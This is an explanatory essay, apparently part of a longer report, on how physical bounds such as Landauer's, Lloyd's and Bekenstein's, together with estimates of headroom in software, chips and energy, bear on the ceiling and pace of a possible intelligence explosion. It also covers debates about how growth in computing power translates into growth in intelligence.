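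### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd combined these limits in an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If it could use all the energy in its mass, 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, it would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

The memory of Lloyd's one-kilogram, one-litre computer depends on how many states its energy can take up in that volume. Lloyd estimated this by treating the contents as radiation and got 2.1 × 10³¹ bits, far below Bekenstein's bound. The radiation would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares the machine to a thermonuclear explosion. Each bit could flip about 10¹⁹ times a second, or roughly ten billion times while light crossed the machine, so most of the work would have to happen in parallel.

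Compressing the machine would shorten the delay. At the extreme, it would become a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres and reach Bekenstein's bound. It would run at the same speed but store only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, and signals would cross it in about the time a bit takes to flip. Lloyd estimates that it would evaporate after about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Physicists don't yet have the theory of quantum gravity they would need to tell whether anyone could use a black hole to compute.

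Errors are a more serious obstacle for the one-litre version. It can only remove them by radiating heat through its surface, so it would overheat unless fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even at that error rate, it would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd concludes that a real machine would have to run below the maximum speed.

He also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. This machine could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. But if each operation erased a bit at room temperature, it would give off at least 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Landauer's bound would therefore limit an irreversible computer long before the quantum limit on speed did.

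These figures are upper limits, and the best machine anyone could build may fall far short of them. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the maximum speed from Lloyd's figure by a factor of a thousand for parallel computing and a billion for serial computing. Even the serial limit is above 10⁴¹ operations a second.

### What the bounds imply about the pace of improvement

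Some of these formulas include the duration of an operation or a signal, but none includes the time between one generation of computers and the next. If chips gave off a million times Landauer's minimum heat for each bit they erased, engineers could remove that excess in a year or in a century without breaking the laws behind the bound. Lloyd likewise treats Moore's law as a product of human ingenuity that physics does not guarantee, but also does not prevent while computers are far from the limits.

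| Bound | What it caps | Value | Does it limit how fast computing can improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | Bits erased per joule of heat | 3.5 × 10²⁰ at 300 K | No. Close to the bound, further growth needs more power or reversible logic |
| Margolus–Levitin | State changes per second for a given energy | 6 × 10³³ per joule; half that for long sequences | No. It limits how fast one machine runs |
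| Bremermann | Bits processed per second for a given mass | 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ per kilogram | No. It also applies to a single machine |
| Bekenstein | Bits stored for a given size and energy | 1.6 × 10⁴² for one kilogram in a one-litre sphere | No. The formula does not involve time |
| Speed of light | Signals across a machine per second | 3 × 10⁹ for a width of 10 cm | Not directly, though it slows any design work that one machine must do step by step |

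## How far present computing is from the limits

Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would be more than 30 OOMs faster than a leading AI chip of 2026, but nobody knows how to build anything like it. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, gives a more practical estimate of the headroom. It estimates how far effective compute could rise if regulation and other human obstacles played no part, by adding up the room for improvement in software, chip technology and the energy available to run chips.

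| Source of growth | Headroom | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 OOMs | 12 |
| Better chips | about 6 OOMs | 18 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 OOMs | 23 |
| More chips, using the Sun's whole output | about 9 OOMs more | 32 |

The running totals match different kinds of intelligence explosion. If AI improved only software, effective compute could rise by up to 12 orders of magnitude. If AI also designed better chips, the limit would be 18, and if machines also built the chips and the power supply, it would be 23 or 32. Forethought called this a rough research note and said growth could slow long before reaching any of these levels.

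### Chips

Forethought measured chips by operations per joule, where an operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The calculation has five steps:

1. Landauer's bound allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule at room temperature.
2. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and gives out 8, so it loses 8. Intermediate steps lose a few more, and Forethought rounded the total to 10.
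3. One joule therefore pays for at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations.
4. The chips of early 2025 managed about 10¹³.
5. The ratio is 3 million, or about 6.5 OOMs, which Forethought rounded down to 6 in its totals.

Most of the gap between present computing and the physical limits is beyond the reach of present chip technology. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates how efficient chips could become with CMOS, the silicon technology used in almost every processor. These chips spend most of their energy switching transistors and charging the wires between them.

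The estimate for transistors multiplies the energy of one switch by the number of switches in an operation. A transistor running at Landauer's bound would be unreliable, so the estimate allows between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, roughly 10 to 350 times the bound. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, and about a tenth of them switch at any one time, so the minimum is 30 switches. Control circuits and other overheads could raise that to 3,000. The energy used by the wires depends on their length, voltage and capacitance (the charge they store per volt). Shorter wires and lower voltages would save a lot of energy, but capacitance per centimetre barely changed between 2007 and 2022.

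Ho and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges. Their central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. After adjusting for precision, this is 207 times the efficiency of the H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip at the time. Forethought's figure of about 2 orders of magnitude within present technology comes from this estimate. The range within one standard deviation of the estimate is wide, from about 40 to about 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

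This limit implies a minimum price for computing. According to Ho and colleagues, an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If the chips became free, the cost of an operation would fall about elevenfold. A 207-fold gain in energy efficiency would then make the total reduction about 2,300-fold, and after that only cheaper electricity could lower the cost further.

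The other 4 OOMs or so would need a different kind of machine, and some of them may be unreachable even then. Forethought assumed that each erasure would use the minimum possible energy. Ho and colleagues think that storing a bit reliably takes 1 to 2 OOMs more energy than that. If an irreversible machine gives off this extra energy as heat, the headroom shrinks from 6.5 OOMs to between 4.5 and 5.5. Reversible computing would raise the limit, but Forethought did not estimate by how much.

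More recent chips make little difference to the estimate. NVIDIA publishes figures for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips, which went into production in 2026. Efficiency depends heavily on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. The table applies Forethought's method at three levels of precision, on the assumption that erasures are proportional to the number of bits.

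| Precision | Operations per joule, whole site | Limit at Landauer's bound | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 7.0 OOMs |
| 8-bit | 7 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 OOMs |
| 4-bit | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 OOMs |

At 8 bits, the precision Forethought used for its limit, the headroom is slightly larger than Forethought estimated, because its starting figure of 10¹³ operations per joule was somewhat high. The site's power also has to run networks and other equipment. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a weaker source than a manufacturer's data sheet, gives 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts for the chip alone. That is 7.6 to 9.7 × 10¹² operations per joule, which still leaves 6.5 to 6.6 OOMs of headroom.

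The brain gives some idea of what is possible without exotic physics. A common but very uncertain estimate is that it performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Since it runs on about 12 watts, that would be roughly 8 × 10¹³ operations per joule. This would make it about twelve times as efficient as the Rubin site at 8 bits, but more than 5 orders of magnitude short of the limit.

### Energy

Forethought estimated how many more chips the world could run by looking at the power they would need. Data centres used 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10 to 20 percent of that, so AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the total. Forethought supposed that this share could grow a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 percent. It also estimated that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Multiplying these factors gives 300,000,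 or about 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounded down to 5. Solar collectors in space could capture roughly a billion times more energy than solar power on Earth.

Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, reports a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy that can be used to check these factors. If energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold each century, people would need solar panels on all the Earth's land in a little under 350 years and the Sun's whole output after 1,350. Those periods imply growth of about 3.5 and 13.5 OOMs. Forethought's factors for energy alone are 3.5 and 12.5 OOMs, so the two estimates agree for the Earth, but Forethought's is about 1 OOM lower for the Sun.

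Reaching Murphy's limit for the Earth would mean collecting sunlight on land that people need for farms, forests and cities, so the real maximum is probably well below 3,000 times present energy use.

The limit for the whole solar system is easier to calculate directly. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. At Landauer's bound and room temperature, that is enough for about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second, or 1.3 × 10⁴⁶ operations at ten erasures each. One 100-megawatt Rubin site performs 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second at 8 bits, about 25 orders of magnitude fewer. This comparison assumes nothing about software, and every input except the number of erasures per operation is either measured or taken from a manufacturer's specification.

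### Software

Software is the largest item in Forethought's estimate, and no constant of nature determines it. A computer with a fixed memory can run only a finite number of programs, so one of them must be the best, but this doesn't show how good the best one is. Forethought tried to estimate that limit by comparing the training of AI models with human learning.

A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years, or roughly 10⁹ seconds. Forethought assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ operations, supposing that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. At full speed and 8-bit precision, the 100-megawatt Rubin site could perform 10²⁴ operations in 24 minutes, but would need four and a half years for 10²⁹. If each operation in GPT-6 were as useful as one in a brain, AI training would have to become 100,000 times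 more efficient to match human learning.

Human learning could be far from the best possible. Davidson and Houlden listed ways an ideal learner might improve on it and estimated a range for each.

| Improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Study of relevant material only | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material | 3 to 300 times |
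| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
| The best of human genetic variation combined in one mind | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct exchange of information between copies, without language | 3 to 10 times |

The range for the amount of data is the widest, and it comes from a rule of thumb for language models, which learn most efficiently with about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable number in the model. A brain has around 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, so it would need 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces of data if the same rule applied. At one piece a second, it takes in only about 10⁹ in 30 years. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a completely different rule.

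Multiplying the low ends of these ranges gives nearly 4 OOMs, and multiplying the high ends gives 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that some of the gains overlapped, so they reduced it to 10. Forethought added these 4 to 10 OOMs to the 5 from the brain comparison, which gave a range of 9 to 15, and took the middle, 12.

Those 12 OOMs describe how much more capable a model could become with the same training compute, not how far developers could reduce the compute needed to train an equally capable model. Davidson and Houlden expect the limit on that reduction to be much closer. A 12-OOM reduction from 10²⁹ operations would leave 10¹⁷, which a single Rubin chip can perform in about six seconds at 8 bits.

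The figure of 10²⁹ operations is also doubtful. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but its training compute appears to be unpublished. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* projected that chip supply would allow training runs of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ operations by 2030. Forethought's figure is at the bottom of that range, but the range is for a date four years after Astra's release, so Astra probably needed less. Each OOM less would narrow the gap with the brain by one OOM. If a model matched people after training with 10²⁷ operations, it would be only 3 OOMs less efficient than human learning, and Forethought's total for software would fall from 12 OOMs to 10. In their own paper, Davidson and Houlden assume 10²⁸ operations for an AI that can automate AI research, and they allow 2 OOMs of error in either direction.

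### The dispute over the software figure

In the online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, a critic asked why a better learning algorithm should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, and noted that physical limits such as Landauer's bound barely constrain the answer. Davidson agreed that this estimate was "especially ungrounded". He said he had interviewed people about how AI might improve on the brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and then had others review the results. He accepted that the real uncertainty was much wider than the paper's ranges.

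He disagreed that the paper contained no evidence about the limit. Some items have a visible basis, such as the hours people spend on focused study. He also argued that 10 OOMs would be a very large gain by historical standards, more than the total efficiency gains in many fields of technology. The largest gain that Davidson and Houlden cite for AI training is 2 OOMs in three years, for GPT-2-level models.

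The critic has the stronger argument about size. Davidson's list gives good reasons to think that software can improve well beyond the brain, because it would be surprising if every item on it were worthless. But neither a historical record of smaller gains nor an expert's guess can establish where gains must end.

Davidson and Houlden's estimate is also more cautious than the work of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes an intelligence explosion month by month. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that the scenario fits ten years of AI progress into 13 months. The two groups differ most on the maximum speed. Forethought's researchers have put the limit at about 100 times the recent pace of AI progress, while the most advanced AI in the AI Futures scenario speeds up AI research about a millionfold.

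The two groups' figures for speed are hard to reconcile unless the ceilings on software improvement are very different. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of the recent tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, or about half an OOM a year. At that pace, 12 OOMs would last 24 years; at 100 times the pace, about three months; and at a million times the pace, about 13 minutes. So either software can improve by far more than 12 OOMs, or a millionfold speed-up would end almost immediately. Physics doesn't settle which is right, because neither group derived its maximum from a physical law.

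Uncertainty about how far software can improve matters most for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. The possible size of such an explosion depends entirely on that number, which is the least certain in Forethought's estimate. Even without any gain in software, Forethought's figures for chips and energy leave room for 11 orders of magnitude of growth on Earth.

### From orders of magnitude to years

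The table below shows how long each kind of growth would take, at a constant rate, to use up its headroom. The rates are recent, except for energy supply, where the rate is Murphy's 2.3 percent.

| Source of growth | Headroom | Growth rate | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present chip technology | 200-fold | 40% a year | 16 years |
| Chips at Landauer's bound | 6.5 OOMs | 40% a year | 45 years |
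| AI's share of electricity | 100-fold | Doubling every year | 7 years |
| Energy captured on Earth | 3,000-fold | 2.3% a year | 350 years |
| The Sun's whole output | A billionfold more | 2.3% a year | 900 years more |
| Software | 12 OOMs | About threefold a year | 24 years |

The rate for chips comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gave roughly the same figure in 2026. Ho and colleagues cite studies that found efficiency doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, and every 2.7 years after that. At the slower rate, chips would take 58 years to reach Landauer's bound.

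Even 40 percent annual growth in efficiency may be hard to maintain. At 16-bit precision, the most efficient chip that Epoch AI listed in 2024, Meta's MTIA, performed up to 2.1 × 10¹² operations per joule. Two years of growth at 40 percent would have raised the leading chip's efficiency to about 4 × 10¹². Based on AgentWiki's power figures, a Rubin chip performs only 1.7 to 2.2 × 10¹² at 16 bits. The comparison is a little unfair to Rubin, which is much more efficient at 8 and 4 bits, the precisions NVIDIA now emphasises. But chip designers can't keep cutting the number of bits, because 4 bits can be halved only twice before a single bit is left. If efficiency grew by 20 percent a year instead of 40, chips would need 82 years to reach Landauer's bound. Such a slowdown would fit the AI researcher Tim Dettmers's view that chips have little useful improvement left, although they would still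 be far from the physical limit.

Energy is an even clearer example of how growth can slow far below a physical limit. The power needed to train leading AI models has been doubling every year, according to Epoch AI. It can grow that quickly while AI uses a tiny share of the world's electricity, but on Forethought's figures, about seven years of doubling would bring that share to between 10 and 30 percent. After that, AI's power use could not keep doubling every year unless the world's total energy supply grew at a similar rate. Murphy based his 2.3 percent on the long-run growth of energy use in the United States, which averaged 2.9 percent a year over about 350 years. Energy supply might grow much faster than that if robots built the power stations.

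Other limits would take much longer to reach. Vinding quotes Lloyd's estimate that the computers of 2000 were 40 orders of magnitude short of the one-kilogram machine, a gap that Moore's law would close in 250 years. He also cites the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, who calculated that Moore's law could not continue for more than 600 years even if a civilisation spread through space at the speed of light. Vinding concludes that growth must fall almost to zero very soon on a cosmic timescale. That is true, but Chalmers's argument requires only a few decades, and these limits are centuries away at the present pace.

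## Whether a high limit on computing means a high limit on intelligence

Physics limits how many operations a computer can perform, but intelligence is not measured in operations. Forethought estimates that effective compute on Earth could grow by another 23 orders of magnitude. Machines with that much compute might be unimaginably more intelligent than people or only somewhat more so, and the physical limits are consistent with both.

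Let f(C) be the highest intelligence that any program can reach with computing power C. If computing power cannot exceed K, intelligence cannot exceed f(K). But f(K) may be much closer to the human level than K is to the power of present computers. For example, if f(C) = 1 − 1/C, increasing C from 1 to 10 raises intelligence from 0 to 0.9, and the next 22 tenfold increases together add less than 0.1.

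A high limit on computing therefore implies a high limit on intelligence only if intelligence keeps rising with computing through most of the range below that limit, and the total rise is large by some standard people would recognise.

Faster computing does not guarantee greater intelligence. Adapting an idea of Vinge's, Walsh (2016) argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) points out that an agent's behaviour does not change if the agent and its surroundings speed up by the same factor. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think between events, which should lead to better decisions, but only if its program uses the time well. According to Hutter, many programs for realistic learning problems level off below the best possible performance, however much computing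 they get.

### A measure with a maximum

Hutter, who is also an AI researcher, asks whether intelligence itself has an upper limit, and first considers games. In a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe, a player can easily learn a perfect strategy, and after that can only get faster.

Chess has a perfect strategy too, which a player could find by searching every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards, assuming that each side always chooses its best move. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a computer that could do this for chess, though probably not for the board game Go. In practice, chess programs can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

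For the real world, Hutter uses a measure that he and Shane Legg published in 2007. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent π has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−L(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ. V is the agent's expected performance there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and L(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments have the most influence. With a suitable encoding of programs, the weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1.

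The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It considers every environment consistent with what it has seen, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the best expected result. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real machines can only approach its score.

Hutter writes that, at face value, such a maximum would make an intelligence explosion impossible. But a scale that stops at 1 may still leave a lot of room for growth. Any quantity x that can grow without limit stays below 1 if we rewrite it as x/(1 + x), which turns 9 into 0.9 and 999 into 0.999.

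Hutter shows that rescaling can also create a singularity. Suppose that perfect chess has intelligence I = 1 and that a program's intelligence at time t is t, so that it rises steadily and reaches perfection at t = 1. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the same program scores 10 when I is 0.9, 100 when I is 0.99 and 1,000 when I is 0.999, and its score goes to infinity as t approaches 1, although its chess is the same on either scale. Hutter prefers the original scale, because an increase of 0.001 in I makes a program only slightly more intelligent.

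The rescaled number can be meaningful, however. If I is the chance of getting one step of a task right, then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of steps up to and including the first mistake. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right will complete a hundred-step task without a mistake 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it will do so 90 percent of the time. So a small gain near the maximum may matter a lot for long tasks. Hutter also allows that a tiny advantage near the top of his scale might decide which agents survive or gain power.

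### What a tenfold increase in computing has achieved

One of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, Thorstad notes, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

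His main evidence is *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which compared computing power with performance in five fields. In each field, performance improved roughly linearly as computing power grew exponentially.

| Field | Gain for each tenfold increase in computing | Data points | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
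| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100 | 5 | 87% |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | Error lower by 0.33 °F | 22 | 94% |
| Drilling for oil (BP) | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 242 points above an opponent should win about 80 percent of the game points. The chess data begin with a 1957 program that played like a novice. By 2021 the best program, Stockfish, had a rating of 3,547. Chess programs' computing power grew by a factor of about 10⁸.

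The gains are slow partly because looking further ahead takes much more computing. Thompson and colleagues explain that if each player has ten possible moves, a program must examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead. Similarly, doubling a weather model's resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing.

The chess figure reflects better software as well as faster hardware. A modern program running on a 1994 personal computer could have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. The builders of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, estimated a gain of about 200 points for each tenfold increase in the machine's speed. Software supplies 12 of the 23 orders of magnitude in Forethought's total. If better chess software were also counted as extra computing, each tenfold increase would have gained fewer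 points.

### How much 23 steps would be

If ability rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in computing, 23 orders of magnitude are 23 steps. In chess that would be a very large gain, since eight steps took programs from novice play to far beyond any human. Stockfish's 2021 rating was 665 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, the best human player on record, a gap of fewer than three steps. At that difference, Carlsen could expect to score about 2 points in 100 games, although the comparison is rough because people and programs are rated on different lists.

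However, the straight lines cannot continue for 23 steps. The average error of three-day temperature forecasts in the United States fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Nine more steps would bring it to zero, and no improvement would be possible in the other 14. The whole protein-folding scale is only 15 steps long. Even in chess, 23 steps would add 5,566 rating points, but a program could earn such a rating only if opponents who already play almost perfectly lost nearly every game to it.

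The apparent size of the steps also depends on the scale. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), describes an alternative rating called ExpElo, which raises a fixed number to the power of the Elo rating. ExpElo predicts results from the ratio of two ratings instead of the difference, and its predictions are identical to Elo's, but steady progress in Elo becomes exponential progress in ExpElo.

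| Way of measuring | One tenfold increase in computing | 23 tenfold increases |
|---|---|---|
| Elo rating, as a difference | Adds 242 points | Adds 5,566 points |
| Elo rating, as a ratio | Multiplies it by 1.12 | Multiplies it by 14 |
| ExpElo rating | Multiplies it by 4 | Multiplies it by about 80 trillion |
| Ability proportional to computing | Multiplies it by 10 | Multiplies it by 10²³ |

The first three rows come from the same chess results. The second uses another curve that Thompson and colleagues fitted, in which the rating is proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.05. This row is the least meaningful of the three, because adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change all the ratios without changing any prediction. But neither Elo nor ExpElo is better justified than the other as a measure of a chess program's intelligence.

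Thorstad anticipates the objection that chess ratings are a poor measure of intelligence, and invites defenders of an intelligence explosion to supply a measure that does grow exponentially. In 2024 he wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible one. A candidate now is the time horizon used by the research organisation METR, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had grown about sixfold over the previous nine months, a rate of elevenfold a year. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so by this measure ability has grown roughly in proportion to it.

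That weakens Thorstad's claim that computing brings linear gains at best, but it doesn't show that intelligence grows exponentially. *General capability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares time horizons with Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which rises in nearly a straight line. It argues that the two graphs are essentially the same except for their vertical scales, and that neither really measures capability. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, Anthropic's step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been a bigger advance than all the progress up to Opus 4.5.

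The time horizon could not measure 23 steps either. A forty-year career is only about four orders of magnitude longer than a working day. No one person could complete a task longer than a career, so nobody could time it.

Thorstad also asks defenders to explain why a large number on their chosen scale should bring a large increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Neither ExpElo nor the time horizon provides that explanation. But his own evidence has the same weakness, since Elo gains don't measure how much better a machine would be at AI research.

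### How close people are to the limit

Chalmers doubts that people are near an upper limit on intelligence, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to it. In his reply to commentators, he adds that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class of computing systems. If so, that class allows an enormous range of intelligence.

Walsh agrees that nothing suggests human intelligence is at or near a limit, but sees equally little reason to think the limit is far above us. He accepts that electronic machines probably have much higher physical limits than brains do. But he argues that intelligence, as a complex phenomenon, may have other limits that don't follow directly from physics. He compares them to Dunbar's number, the limit of between 100 and 250 people on the size of stable human social groups.

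Dunbar's number is a weak example for Walsh's argument because it comes from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates, which suggests that a larger brain would raise the limit. In 2016, Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that their intelligence would then grow exponentially.

Chalmers's argument also has a gap. Evolution stopping just below the limit would be a coincidence only if the two were unrelated. A larger brain needs more food, so evolution tends to stop where the benefit of extra intelligence no longer outweighs the extra food it requires. If the benefits of intelligence level off just above the human level, we should expect evolution to have stopped there. However, a computer's resource needs are very different from a brain's, so the brain size that was best for survival need not be close to the best possible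 for a machine.

Hutter takes a position between the two. He argues that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, in ways that go beyond speed, and he sees no good argument that the series should end with us. He doubts that people are already close to as good as possible at achieving their goals, but he cannot rule it out.

Games provide some direct evidence. People can play perfect tic-tac-toe, so they have reached the limit in that game, but in chess and Go they are well below it. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's rating was more than 1,300 points above the human champion's. In chess, a single straight line fits programs from novice level to far above the best humans and explains 88 percent of the variation. If human play had been close to the limit, progress should have flattened around the champion's level. This favours Chalmers, although chess and Go, unlike most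 real problems, have fixed rules and a board that both players can see.

### Limits set by the task

Some problems remain hard however intelligent the solver is, partly because there are so many possibilities to consider. In chess there can be 400 positions after each player has made one move, and in Go more than 130,000. If the possibilities kept multiplying at those rates, 23 orders of magnitude more computing would extend an exhaustive search by about nine moves for each player in chess and fewer than five in Go.

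Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, expects that superintelligent AI would not solve every mathematical problem at once, for the same reason that it would not immediately prove chess to be a draw under perfect play. Walsh points out more generally that even exponential growth in computing cannot keep up with problems whose computing requirements grow faster still, and that no amount of computing can solve undecidable problems, which no procedure answers correctly in every case.

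These limits do not cap machine intelligence near the human level, though. Programs became far better than people at chess and Go without searching every possibility. A machine could beat every human opponent without ever proving what result perfect play leads to. Walsh concedes that much of AI relies on heuristics, which are methods that usually work well on problems too hard to solve exactly, but he adds that heuristics also have limits.

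Chaotic systems set a different kind of limit, because small errors in what we know about the present grow quickly. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days, since ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. More computing does not improve the measurements. Forecasters can run a model many times with slightly different starting conditions, which takes 50 to 100 times as much computing, but those runs mainly show how uncertain the forecast is.

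Even where more computing helps, it takes a lot more to produce the gains. Based on the lines that Thompson and colleagues fitted, a seven-day forecast would need more than a million times as much computing to be as accurate as a three-day forecast was in 2017.

Lack of information can limit a machine even where nothing is chaotic. Hutter notes that an agent that speeds up while the world stays the same gets less new information for each hour of its thinking. It can reason more carefully about what it already knows, but that may help only up to a point. A doctor who thinks a million times faster still has to wait for a patient's test results. Hutter suggests that if people were already near the upper limit of intelligence, machines with enormous computing power but senses like ours might be more intelligent than we are but still comprehensible to us.

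This limit varies with the kind of work. Mathematicians and programmers can often check an idea without waiting for the outside world, so extra computing could help them more than it helps a biologist who needs a result from a living animal. The argument for an intelligence explosion depends most on AI research, which involves a lot of programming but also experiments on large computers.

### Evidence that would change the estimate

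The most useful measurement would be how much more AI research a system completes with ten times as much effective compute. Research output is closer than chess ratings to the ability the argument depends on. It also has natural units, because a system that makes the same discoveries in half the time is twice as productive.

The gain per step wouldn't have to be large. Over 23 steps, a constant gain of 10 percent would multiply research output by about 9, and a constant gain of 35 percent would multiply it by about a thousand, the upper end of Loosemore and Goertzel's minimum for machine intelligence. If software had no room to improve, only 11 steps would remain, and the same thousandfold increase would need a gain of 87 percent per step. Evidence that gains shrink as systems pass the human level would support Walsh, while evidence of steady gains well above that level would support Chalmers.

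A second test would separate the limits on thinking from the limits on information. Researchers could give a system more and more computing to answer forecasting questions, but no new data. If its forecasts levelled off near the accuracy of the best human forecasters, people would already be close to the limit for that task. If they kept improving beyond that level, people would be leaving information unused, and more computing would still help.

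## What growth looks like under a distant ceiling

A ceiling on machine intelligence would eventually stop its growth, but growth could approach the ceiling in very different ways. It might continue at full speed until it neared the ceiling, slow down from the beginning, or accelerate most of the way up. Three equations with the same starting point and ceiling show how much the difference matters.

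### Three curves with one ceiling

In each equation I is the level, the starting level is 1, and the ceiling K is a million.

- **Logistic:** dI/dt = gI(1 − I/K)
- **Gompertz:** dI/dt = gI × ln(K/I)/ln K
- **Capped hyperbolic:** dI/dt = gI²(1 − I/K)

The constant g sets the initial pace. For the logistic and Gompertz curves it is ln 2 per year, so both begin at a rate that would double the level in a year. For the capped hyperbolic curve it is 0.5 per year, so the first doubling takes a year, and without the cap the level would become infinite after two years.

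In logistic growth, the relative growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. With a ceiling of one million, the rate at a level of 1,000 is only 0.1 percent lower than it would be without a ceiling. Absolute growth starts to slow at half a million, after about 20 years.

On a Gompertz curve, the relative growth rate falls steadily as the logarithm of the level rises. In orders of magnitude, 1,000 is halfway from 1 to the ceiling of a million, so the rate has already halved there. The curve takes about 14 years, instead of 10, to reach 1,000, and nearly 60 years to reach half the ceiling.

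The capped hyperbolic curve keeps accelerating until it reaches half the ceiling. It gets there slightly after the uncapped curve would have become infinite. The delay is (ln K − 2)/K of the time the uncapped curve takes to become infinite, or about 0.001 percent, which is 12 minutes if that time is two years.

| | Logistic | Gompertz | Capped hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches 1,000 | After 10 years | After 13.8 years | 17 hours before two years |
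| Relative growth rate at 1,000, compared with the start | 99.9% | 50% | 999 times as high |
| Reaches 500,000 | After 19.9 years | After 59.6 years | 12 minutes after two years |
| Relative growth rate at 500,000, compared with the start | 50% | 5% | 250,000 times as high |

Raising the ceiling from a million to a trillion gives the logistic curve another 20 years of nearly exponential growth. The Gompertz curve reaches 1,000 in 11.5 years instead of 13.8, and at that point it still has three-quarters of its initial growth rate. The hyperbolic curve reaches half a trillion within two milliseconds of the two-year mark.

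When growth starts to slow therefore depends on how obstacles build up along the way, as well as on how distant the ceiling is. If the obstacles matter only near the ceiling, as in the logistic equation, the distance to it is a good guide to how long fast growth can last. But if each order of magnitude is harder to achieve than the one before, growth slows long before it nears the ceiling, even if the ceiling is a million times the present level.

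In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) defends hyperbolic models on the grounds that a hyperbola may describe growth across many orders of magnitude, even if only for a short time. That would make it a successful model even though growth never becomes infinite. He also points out that the ceiling in such an equation need not be the physical limit. The best possible neural network, for example, may fall far short of the best use of a given amount of computing, and growth might stall even lower because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

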